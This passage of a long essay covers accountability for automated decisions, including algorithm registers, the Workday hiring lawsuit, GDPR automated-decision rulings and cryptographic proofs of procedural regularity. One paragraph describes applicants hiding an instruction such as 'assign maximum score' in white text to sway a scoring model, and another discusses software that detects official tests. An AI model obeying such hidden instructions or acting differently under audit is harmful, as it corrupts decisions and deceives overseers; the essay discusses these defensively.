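Governments have also tried to make their automated systems accountable by listing them in public registers. In *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) assessed two German platforms against a checklist they derived from a proposal for a national register. They found several gaps, especially in information about training data and risk assessments. Germany has no federal register, and neither platform was built as a comprehensive one, so the gaps are unsurprising. The proposal would let any user send feedback on an entry, which is less than a right to a reply.

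The Netherlands has had a national register since December 2022. Peljto and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, which found that over half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Oversight authorities and campaign groups told Nieuwenhuizen that the information was of limited use.

Nieuwenhuizen also found that completing a register entry made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. This could prevent some bad decisions even if no member of the public ever read the register. However, the civil servants were examining their own work and did not have to defend their conclusions to anyone outside.

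Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 departments and agencies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry for *Bureaucratic Silences* and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries describe what each system can do, who developed it and what data it uses, but systematically leave out how much discretion officials keep, what training they need and how they deal with uncertain results. Das and colleagues call this "visibility without contestability". They studied only the register, so an entry that omits training does not show that officials received none. But a member of the public cannot tell from the register whether an official could have overruled the system in her case.

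Canada has published much more about the system that sorts temporary visa applications by risk and so influences how officers handle them. The immigration department released a review by the National Research Council and an impact assessment, a questionnaire that covers subjects such as human oversight, recourse and the system's effect on people's rights. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with discussions among visa applicants on Reddit.

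The documents emphasise transparency, procedural safeguards and limited effects, while the applicants were trying to work out the reasons for decisions by comparing their cases with those of strangers. This is a kind of amateur audit based on outputs, and it relies on a small sample of volunteers. People with refusals or long delays may be more likely to post, and they often cannot tell whether the software, an officer or a backlog was responsible. The discussions are therefore weak evidence about how the system works, but good evidence that the published documents did not answer these applicants' questions.

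Das and colleagues also found that applicants' experiences depended on their nationality and position in the world, although the department presents its procedure as uniform. Waiting itself did serious harm by disrupting plans for work and family, and the impact assessment did not adequately account for this. An applicant can learn from the assessment how the department rated the system's risks, but not why her application has taken so long or which official has to explain the delay.

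## When the law lets outputs demand an answer

The Canadian visa applicants could not find out which official had to explain a delay. In other situations, the law gives people someone to ask. Anti-discrimination law lets people challenge a practice because of its effects on a group, and can make the decision-maker justify it. Such a challenge needs many outputs as evidence. Data protection law lets a person ask about the decision in her own case, and she needs only her own refusal to do so.

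### From a disparity to a justification

In American law, a practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, such as women or people of one race. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that the decision-maker meant to discriminate. Suppose an employer's screening software sends 300 of 500 men (60%) and 240 of 500 women (48%) on to an interview. Some of the rejected women sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work. Their case can go through three stages.

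1. The women have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice behind it and show that the practice caused it.
2. If they succeed, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, which has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer shows this, the women can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that would serve the employer's needs and that it refuses to adopt.

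Suppose the software rejects anyone who has spent more than a year out of work, which is true of more women than men. The employer might produce records showing that people with such gaps make more mistakes in their first months. The women could reply that a short skills test predicts mistakes equally well and that 57% of women would pass it. If the employer has no such records, it loses at the second stage, and the women don't have to explain why anyone chose the rule.

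The consumer group had no such leverage because the lender could ignore its letter without consequence, whereas an employer that stays silent at the second stage loses the case. The shift also puts the burden of proof on the party with better access to the facts, since the women can count interviews but only the employer can readily find out why its software penalises career breaks. In Cen and Alur's audits, by contrast, the burden stays on one side throughout.

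Underdetermination is still a problem at the first stage, because the women have to connect the disparity to a practice. If the software weighs 30 inputs, they may not know which one produces the gap. Title VII helps by letting a court treat the whole decision process as one practice when its parts cannot be separated for analysis. The women can also use discovery, the phase of a lawsuit when each side can demand relevant evidence from the other.

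Employers have an easier defence against claims of age discrimination, which fall under a separate statute. They need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is the rule of thumb that an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for further investigation. American federal agencies adopted it in 1978. In the example, the women's impact ratio is

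0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80,

which is exactly four-fifths and therefore not below it. If the software had selected one woman fewer, the ratio would have been 0.797 and the employer would have failed.

The ratio does not depend on the number of applicants. Suppose the software selects 60% of men and 48% of women. With 500 applicants of each sex, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear by chance only once or twice in ten thousand samples if the software treated the sexes alike. With 25 of each, the same rates would mean 15 men and 12 women, and chance would produce such a gap nearly half the time. The agencies' guidelines therefore allow a smaller disparity to count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one to be discounted if it rests on very few people.

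The result also depends on which outcome an analyst counts. Software that selects 98% of men and 90% of women passes easily with a ratio of 0.92, although it rejects women five times as often as men. For these reasons, the rule is better for choosing cases to investigate than for deciding whether an employer broke the law. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 can still win by justifying the practice, and one with a ratio of 0.85 can still lose.

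### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using software from Workday, an American supplier of personnel systems, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. He sued Workday in February 2023. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him file a more detailed one.

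After Mobley amended his complaint, Judge Rita Lin let his claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability proceed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Lin reasoned that the number and timing of the rejections, together with Mobley's allegations about biased training data and personality tests, supported a plausible inference that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications. She distinguished an earlier case in which a man had offered only one data point, his own dismissal.

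Mobley's rejections got him as far as discovery because a plausible inference is a low standard. On their own, they would be weak proof of discrimination, since they include no comparison with other applicants. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness's testimony. In 2024, people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software, and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had an independent one-in-13 chance, about one person in 3,000 would fail 100 times in a row. Long runs of rejections must be more common than that, because the real chances are not independent. Someone who applies for crowded vacancies or has an unusual CV may fail repeatedly for the same innocent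 reason.

The outputs did not help Mobley prove intent. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged only that Workday knew about the effects of its software, which is not enough. He could restore those claims if discovery produced evidence of intent.

Workday also argued that it was only a software vendor and that the employers made the decisions. Lin asked its lawyer to imagine a vendor that builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers without telling them. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would fail unless the employer knew what was happening. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent when the employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. A company that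 sells a spreadsheet is not an agent in this sense, even if an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by age, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire. The ruling partly solves the problem of many hands, since an applicant can sue the company that knows most about the software.

### The Workday case by late 2026

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective claim about age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday then argued that the age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, but HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts have taken Workday's view, so a similar claim could fail in Chicago or Atlanta. In June 2026, she let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court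 Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be directly liable under that law for what it does from its California headquarters, even if the applicants live elsewhere.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring class actions on behalf of rejected applicants across the country. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two documents Workday submitted in response on 10 November. The company opposed the class actions and asked Lin to break up the age collective. It said there was no evidence that its AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, and that each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. The plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the discovery data did not include applicants' ages, and had declined to give an opinion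 on causation.

The plaintiffs' written statements cover 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and Workday says they describe the same outcomes at both, rejection or silence. This similarity doesn't show that the features had no effect, because most applications fail everywhere, and people who join a lawsuit about rejection will have rejections to report from both kinds of employer. A fair test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at employers with the feature and at employers without it. Analysts would need the applicants' ages, or at least a substitute such as graduation dates.

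Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The case already shows that a right to demand evidence does not guarantee that useful evidence exists, since nobody can calculate a selection rate by age from records that omit age.

### Federal agencies step back

Mobley has had to rely increasingly on his own lawyers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, supported him in 2024 when Workday moved to dismiss his amended complaint. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency later deleted the hiring software guidance it had cited in his support. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. That September, the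 EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

The order changed what federal agencies do but could not change the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so applicants can still sue, as can states under their own laws. The practical loss is still considerable, because an agency can investigate an employer before any applicant suspects a pattern, while a private plaintiff has to notice the pattern and then find lawyers willing to spend years on the case. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* called the legal landscape "fractured" in February 2026.

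### A right to ask about one decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over automated decisions without requiring them to show a pattern. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example.

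Article 22 of the GDPR lets an organisation make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. European data protection authorities have read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. They have also said that human involvement must be meaningful, so the article still applies if a clerk simply approves every score.

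The right to information is in other articles, which require organisations to tell people that automated decision-making exists and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". An applicant can request this after a single refusal. If the lender had to comply, the 62-year-old it refused because of her age could ask why without first finding 499 other women.

American law gives people narrower rights of this kind. Lenders must tell a refused applicant the main reasons, but employers generally do not have to explain a rejection. California's privacy regulator has adopted wider rules on automated decisions, which organisations must follow from 1 January 2027.

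### Credit scores and trade secrets

Many lenders buy a score from a credit bureau and then make the decision themselves. The EU Court of Justice considered this arrangement in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. A woman whom a lender had refused wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had scored her. If the score only prepared for the lender's decision, SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender might know only the score and not how it was produced. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Like Lin's ruling on vendors, this prevents a situation in which neither company is responsible.

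The judgment does not cover every score. Suppose a lender refuses 97% of applicants who score below 40 and approves 95% of those above. These outputs are good evidence that the lender draws strongly on the score. The case is much harder if a lender approves 55% of one group and 65% of the other.

The court considered what counts as an adequate explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. The residents' group learned this kind of thing by submitting every possible parking application, whereas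 here the company has to supply the information.

Companies often refuse such requests by citing trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide proper information.

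This procedure also partly addresses the bouncer problem. A refused applicant cannot tell from one letter whether the stated reason is true, even if the law requires it to be. An authority can compare the letter with the rule, but only if it receives the rule the company actually used, and most requests never reach an authority.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began with a complaint from a French human rights organisation in 2020, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned 171 French drivers and incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system temporarily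 deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

CNIL, the French data protection authority, worked with its Dutch counterpart throughout. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports the central finding that Uber's deactivations of drivers' accounts were automated decisions, because of the "complete absence of human intervention", and that they significantly affected drivers, because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money through Uber.

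Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed, and no court has given a final decision. In an account carried by Euronext, the company disputes part of the finding, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations.

The decisive question was whether a person had taken part in the deactivations. A sudden deactivation could make drivers suspect that no one had, which gave them a reason to complain, but they could not establish it themselves. The authority had the powers to find out, because an investigator can check staff records, system logs and internal procedures. The drivers did not need to show that Uber had deactivated one group more often than another, or that any of them was innocent of fraud, and a sample of 171 volunteers would have been poor evidence for either claim.

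However, the process took about six years from complaint to fine. The money does not go to the drivers, and those who lost income would have to claim compensation separately.

### When an official signs

The United Kingdom has kept rights of this kind, but since 5 February 2026 its version of the GDPR has generally permitted significant automated decisions if organisations follow safeguards, with tighter limits on sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards, set out in Article 22C, let a person receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

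*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that these safeguards do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. Suppose a council's software recommends refusing a woman's benefit claim and an official agrees after reading her file. She has no rights under Article 22C, even though the official might have approved the claim without the recommendation.

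The limit makes sense if the official really considers the case, because the woman already has what human intervention is supposed to give her. But it also lets an organisation avoid the safeguards by adding a reviewer, so it matters whether the review is meaningful. Outputs provide some evidence of this. If an official handles 1,000 recommendations at 30 seconds each and disagrees with two, she may be approving them without considering them. She may instead be reviewing carefully and finding that the software is nearly always right, although 30 seconds per case makes this less likely. The council could test this by adding some plainly wrong recommendations and seeing whether she catches them, which is another use for canaries.

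Workers have a similar interest in knowing what reviewers can do. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* recommends that companies publish how much authority reviewers have to make decisions and what training they receive, but this is not a legal duty.

People not covered by Article 22C may have another argument if a public authority made the decision. A 1976 British ruling known as Tameside requires an authority to take reasonable steps to get the information it needs. Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation should therefore inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and should inquire further the more heavily she relies on it.

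This would give audits of outputs a legal use, since a council that had never checked its software's error rate could struggle to defend relying on that software. However, Huq is proposing how courts should apply the duty, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The duty also doesn't help customers of private lenders.

### South Africa's automated grant checks

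Courts can also examine a system's effects and its rules together. In May 2020 South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, worth 370 rand (about $23) a month by 2026, for people with no income and no other grant. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), regulations passed in April 2022 restricted applications to an online form. Automated checks of bank accounts and government databases decided many cases, and applicants could appeal only online.

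About 16 million people received the grant at first, but by 2022 the number had fallen to 5.6 million. The government itself estimated that about 18.3 million people were in need, so fewer than a third of the grant's target group were receiving it. This makes it hard to explain the fall as the removal of people who had never qualified, although the fall alone does not prove that the checks were wrong.

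Under the rules, the system could treat any bank deposit as income. An eligible woman with no earnings could lose the grant because her brother lent her 500 rand or because she received money on behalf of a neighbour. This criterion was written in the rules, so nobody had to infer it from millions of refusals. Some of the errors therefore came from the system's design and would have occurred even if the software had worked perfectly.

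The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, brought the case with the campaign group #PayTheGrants in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal listed the case for hearing on 25 August 2026.

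The claimants had advantages that Mobley lacks. The grant had one administrator, published regulations, and official figures for the people it was meant to reach, whereas Workday has more than 11,500 customers, who configure its software in different ways. The claimants also had a constitutional right to social assistance, so they did not have to show that the system treated one group worse than another. The remedy was also broader, because striking down a regulation helps people who never joined the case.

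### Whom each route leaves out

The American rules on disparate impact in hiring and the European rights over automated decisions require different evidence.

| | Disparate impact | European rights over automated decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs needed | Selection rates for at least two groups | One decision about the person asking |
| What the person has to show | A disparity, and a practice that caused it | A significant decision made without meaningful human involvement |
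| What the decision-maker has to show | That the practice is justified | That the law permitted the decision and that it followed the safeguards |
| Usual result of success | A change of practice, a job or compensation | An explanation, a human review or a fine on the company |

A disparate impact claim does little to help someone harmed by an isolated mistake. If software rejects a candidate because it misread one date on her CV, she has no disparity to show, however bad the error. Members of a small group may also struggle to show a disparity. An employer with six disabled applicants a year may treat them badly without ever producing a statistically significant difference. People the software disfavours because of their postcode have no claim either, unless postcode is closely enough connected to a protected characteristic such as race.

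The European rights can help with an isolated mistake, but they are poorly suited to finding discrimination. A woman may receive a clear and accurate explanation that the software rejected her for a career break, but she would need other people's results to discover that the same rule rejects women much more often than men. European law also prohibits indirect discrimination, the equivalent of disparate impact, and the Dutch investigation of childcare allowances used counts of decisions as evidence of it. A European applicant may therefore be able to use both these rights and discrimination law, but would need different evidence for each.

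Both routes are hard to use for an applicant who does not know that software assessed her. Workday's main argument against the age collective is that most of its members cannot show that the disputed features ever scored them. A European applicant could ask each employer for the personal data it holds about her, which would normally include any score. If thousands of applicants made such requests and pooled the answers along with their ages, they could begin to build the comparison that Mobley's lawyers have so far been unable to make.

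## Building systems whose decisions can be checked

Gaps in the evidence, like the missing ages in Mobley's case, are hard to fill afterwards. Kroll and colleagues therefore want providers to plan for later review when they design a system. They argue that the tools available during design are far more powerful than any an outsider can add later. They admit that their own methods cannot fix a badly designed system once it is running.

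### Why publishing the code is not enough

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to demonstrate that a process is fair.

Reading a system's source code is often not enough to check its decisions, because even experts can misread code. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write a simple program that looks correct to other programmers who read it but secretly does something wrong, such as miscounting votes. With machine learning, the code does not contain the rule that decides cases.

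A reader who understood the lender's code perfectly would still not know whether the lender had run it on her application. Many American jurisdictions require officials to use certified voting software, but officials have often installed newer, uncertified versions to add functions or fix bugs. Reading a lottery's code also wouldn't tell anyone whether the operator ran it once or ran it fifty times and announced their preferred result.

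A lender can prove some facts about its rule while keeping the rule secret, so disclosure is often unnecessary. This is useful when secrecy has a good purpose. For example, if a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, tax cheats would learn to avoid them.

Publishing a model can still be useful despite this argument, because anyone can then query it without the lender's knowledge. In a shorter statement of their position, Kroll and colleagues propose to supplement transparency, not replace it.

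### Procedural regularity

The property that Kroll and colleagues most want providers to prove is procedural regularity, which means that decisions follow rules fixed in advance and applied in the same way to every case. It has four parts:

- The provider uses the same rule for every decision.
- It fixes and records the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
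- No interested party controls any random numbers that the rule uses.

The idea comes from due process, the American constitutional principle that government must follow fair procedures. Fixing the rule early matters because a rule can target someone without naming her. If a tax authority gave extra weight to one combination of postcode, sex and month of birth, it could single out a few people it wanted to audit.

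### How the lender could prove it

The lender needs two cryptographic tools. One is a commitment, which fixes the lender's rule without revealing it. The lender adds a long random number, called the opening key, to the file that contains its rule and puts both through a hash function, which turns them into a short string of characters. The lender then publishes the string. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the lender cannot find a different rule and key that produce the same string.

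The key matters most when the secret is short. Without the key, anyone could find out whether a commitment contained "approved" or "refused" by hashing both words and comparing the results with the commitment.

A commitment alone does not stop the lender from sealing a meaningless file or destroying the key. A court could then punish the lender and assume the worst about the missing rule, but it would not know what the rule had been.

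The other tool, a zero-knowledge proof, lets the lender prove a statement about the sealed rule without opening it. In a common teaching example, a colour-blind man has two balls that differ only in colour, and he doubts that they differ at all. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or does not, and asks his friend whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still does not know what colour either one is.

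In many systems for proofs about software, the prover turns the steps of a computation into equations between polynomials, and the verifier checks them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier chooses from N points, a false equation passes with probability at most d/N. With d = 1,000 and N = 2^124, this is less than one in 10^34.

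Applied to the lender, the scheme has five steps.

1. Before accepting applications, the lender publishes commitment A, which contains its decision rule, somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. An applicant sends in her form. The lender adds the credit history it has bought and makes commitment B to all this data.
3. It runs the rule, refuses her, and makes commitment C to the decision.
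4. It sends her the decision, the opening keys for B and C, and a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, gives the decision in C.
5. Software on her phone checks the proof and confirms that A is the string the lender published.

She now knows that the lender decided her case with a rule it had fixed beforehand, and other applicants who check against the same string know that the lender used that rule for them too. If she sues, a court can order the lender to open A, and the lender cannot substitute a more respectable rule. This helps with the bouncer problem, because an authority that checks her refusal letter can be sure it has the rule the lender used.

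The lender can also prove some facts about how it treated the applicant, such as that her sex made no difference. Its software can compute the decision again with her sex reversed, and the proof can cover both results. An outsider may need many tests to find one pair of applications that differ only in sex but get different decisions. The proof shows immediately whether sex changed this applicant's result, although it would not detect discrimination through her postcode.

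### Random choices that nobody can steer

In the school lottery with 60 places for 300 applicants, an official who could secretly rerun the draw would need only five attempts on average to get a governor's daughter in.

Kroll and colleagues propose making the draw repeatable. A computer can expand one number, called the seed, into all the random-looking numbers that a lottery needs, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. The school then has to show that it did not choose a seed that gave the result it wanted. The school, the parents' association and a local newspaper could each commit to a secret 30-digit number, then reveal the numbers, add them up and use the last 30 digits of the total as the seed. If even one of them chose at random, the others could not control the seed. Someone who disliked the result could still refuse to reveal a number, so the school would have to decide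 in advance what happens then. It would also have to fix the order of the applicants in advance, because rearranging the list could change who wins.

Kroll and colleagues applied these ideas to the Diversity Visa Lottery. Through this lottery, the State Department grants permanent residence to 50,000 people a year from countries that have recently sent few immigrants to the United States. The department sorts applicants by country of birth, puts each list in random order, and takes a calculated number from the top. Winners receive visas if they pass a screening.

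Some applicants suspected that the department favoured certain people, and winners risked reprisals at home from people who thought the visas were a reward for secretly helping the United States. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management led the department to announce incorrect results. Nobody could repeat a draw to check it, because the software took fresh random numbers from the computer's operating system each time. Publishing the list of entrants would have violated their privacy, and publishing anonymous entry numbers would not have helped much, because an official could still have assigned a winning number to a friend afterwards.

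In the proposed redesign, the department would publish a commitment to its software well before the draw, and commitments to all the applications. It would create the seed at a public ceremony, perhaps with contributions from non-governmental organisations and the applicants themselves. After the draw, it would publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications, produced the announced winners. Anyone could check the proof without learning who had entered.

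The redesign has a weakness that Kroll and colleagues mention in a footnote. An official could add invented applicants to the draw and give any places they won to people the official chose. Methods from secure electronic voting can address this, but they are not simple to apply.

### What proofs cost by late 2026

When Kroll and colleagues wrote, proofs about large machine-learned models were far too slow to use. In November 2025, *DiFR* still called them impractical for language models in production, citing an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Proofs were slow, but the estimate was pessimistic because it multiplied the time for one pass through the model by the number of tokens, although a single proof can cover a whole sequence.

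A year later, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a complete 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Proving the run took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents. Checking the proof takes about 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor.

The proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary language models round fractions in ways that can vary from run to run. A provider would have to serve this version to users, and it picks the same most likely next token as the original model at only 86.3% of positions. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so Solberg recommends the system for auditing models whose weights are already public.

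Anthropic's FlashProve, also from November 2026, keeps the weights secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for users to confirm which model answered them, which they cannot reliably judge from the answer alone. According to Solberg, it works on a model with about 400 billion parameters but handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof checks a single token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. With that overhead, few companies would prove every chatbot answer, but they could prove a random sample or any disputed answers.

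A lender's model is usually much smaller than a language model. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that proved the fairness of a secret model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. *ZK-SR117* (2026) is closer to the lender's case. It proved the approval gap for 32,768 real American mortgage applications from 2022 without exposing the model or the customers' data, and the proved gap was within 0.29 percentage points of the true one. The applications were split into 32 batches, and each took less than four seconds to prove, or about two minutes altogether, so computing time is no longer a strong reason to avoid this kind of audit.

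### Trusting a chip instead

Remote attestation requires less computation but relies on hardware. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the computer's operator cannot read or alter. When a program starts there, the processor computes a fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. An outsider can then check that the fingerprint matches the approved program.

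*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, April 2026) applies this to public agencies that use a language model to help assess research proposals. The agency wants to hide its scoring guide so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to the model, but a rejected applicant wants evidence that the agency used the guide it had approved.

The agency first publishes fingerprints of the approved model, scoring guide and instructions. When a proposal arrives, software records a fingerprint of the original file and strips out anything a human reader would not see, because an applicant could hide an instruction such as "assign maximum score" in white text. The software keeps a record of suspicious content so an auditor can see what it removed. The model then scores the proposal inside the protected area, which signs a bundle containing the scores, the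 time and all the fingerprints. A human panel makes the final decision.

An auditor with the bundle can tell whether the agency swapped the model, altered the proposal or changed the scores afterwards. Bicakci stresses that attestation does not show that the scores are fair or scientifically sound. Attestation also depends on the honesty and competence of the chip's manufacturer, and on who maintains the list of approved fingerprints. The agency has a conflict of interest if it keeps the list. Bicakci describes a design but reports no trial of it.

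Bicakci chose attestation partly because zero-knowledge proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters were too expensive. That reason has weakened since April. Solberg's system proves 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, which would cost about 28 cents at the same hourly price, or $1,400 for 5,000 long proposals. However, anyone who checks such a proof must see the model's instructions, including the scoring guide, so the agency could show the proof to an auditor but not to applicants.

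### Keeping records of the whole process

Proofs and attestation cover what a computer did, but many questions about the lender concern its staff, such as who decided that postcodes should count. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose "reviewability", which means keeping the records people will need to review both individual decisions and the process behind them. They borrow the approach from administrative law, which examines how human officials reach decisions.

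The lender would keep records at each of four stages.

| Stage | Examples of what the lender would record |
| --- | --- |
| Commissioning | Why it wanted the software and what it required of it |
| Building the model | Which past loans it used, who chose the inputs, and the test results |
| Making decisions | The data and score for each applicant, and whether an employee overruled the software |
| Investigation | Complaints, checks for unfair effects, and what it did about them |

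Cobbe and colleagues want information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who receive it, rather than a record of everything. A regulator and a refused applicant might therefore need different records.

A related idea for systems that pass data between organisations is decision provenance, which means recording where data came from, how it moved and which decisions it influenced. Suppose a credit bureau adds a stranger's debt to an applicant's file, and the lender refuses the application. A provenance record could show that the refusal depended on that entry, that the bureau supplied it, and which other lenders received it. The three companies behind the lender's decisions would find it harder to blame one another.

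*Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that the creators of reviewability left the format of the records to future guidance. It recommends that each decision be understandable from a single record, made when the organisation issues the decision. A reviewer would then not have to piece the decision together from scattered files years later. But such records cost money to keep, and a detailed archive of refused applicants holds a lot of sensitive information.

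Records can also be false. Kroll and colleagues warn that people can rewrite a computer's logs as easily as any other file, and that hackers often do. If the lender published a daily commitment to its logs, others could detect later changes but not entries that were false from the start. An honest memo about why postcodes count is still better evidence of the lender's reasons than any proof about its software.

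### Unjust rules, false data and unwilling providers

A rule applied consistently can still be unjust. South Africa's grant system could treat any bank deposit as income. With commitments and proofs, the government could have shown a woman whose brother had lent her 500 rand that it had applied this rule to her correctly, and she would still have lost her grant. Kroll and colleagues accept that a correct program may implement a bad policy, but they argue that it is fruitless to ask whether a system is fair without procedural regularity as a basis. This is too strong, because the High Court struck down the South African rules without any such proof, and a 14-point approval gap harms women whether or not the lender applies its rule consistently. Regularity still helps critics find out which rule to challenge and whether it will be in use next month.

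A proof can't detect false data because it covers only the computation. If the bureau's file lists a debt the applicant never had, the proof of her refusal will still pass every check. But opening commitment B helps her find the mistake by showing her the data the lender used. The lender can then rerun the committed rule on corrected data and prove the new result. Glenn Rodríguez needed something like this to contest his COMPAS score.

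The hardest objection to answer is that these methods need the provider's cooperation. A consumer group can collect refusal letters without the lender's permission, but only the lender can commit to its rule. Companies with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer. A legislature could make the methods compulsory, which is more reasonable than it was in 2017 because small models now require little computation to prove. Even then, a proof is only evidence, and someone would need the power to act on it.

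### Where outputs are still needed

Built-in evidence addresses several of the difficulties that outside observers face, though each solution has limits.

| Difficulty | What built-in evidence can do | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lender changes its software after an audit | Reveal the change, because the old commitment no longer fits | Whether the new version treats people worse |
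| The lender gives auditors special answers | Prove that one committed rule produced every answer | Whether that rule recognises test applications |
| The lender invents a reason for a refusal | Let a court open the rule it actually used | Whether the rule is justified |
| An official reruns a lottery | Fix the seed and entries so that anyone authorised can repeat the draw | Whether some entries are fake |
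| A bug refuses people with 40 years in one job | Prove that the software with the bug made the decision | That there is a bug at all |

The second row matters because a provider can cheat while running the same program in every case. Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions with software that detected official tests. A proof that every car ran that software would not have exposed the cheating, so measurements on the road were still necessary.

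Commitments also make output tests more useful. In the city of 1,000 applicants, the auditor could not rule out a later gap of 90 points, because the lender could change the 900 decisions she had not examined. Suppose the lender commits to its rule and to all 1,000 applications before she draws her random sample, and later proves that it made every decision by applying that rule to those applications. The remaining decisions then cannot depend on which cases she chose, so her ordinary margin of error of 19 points applies.

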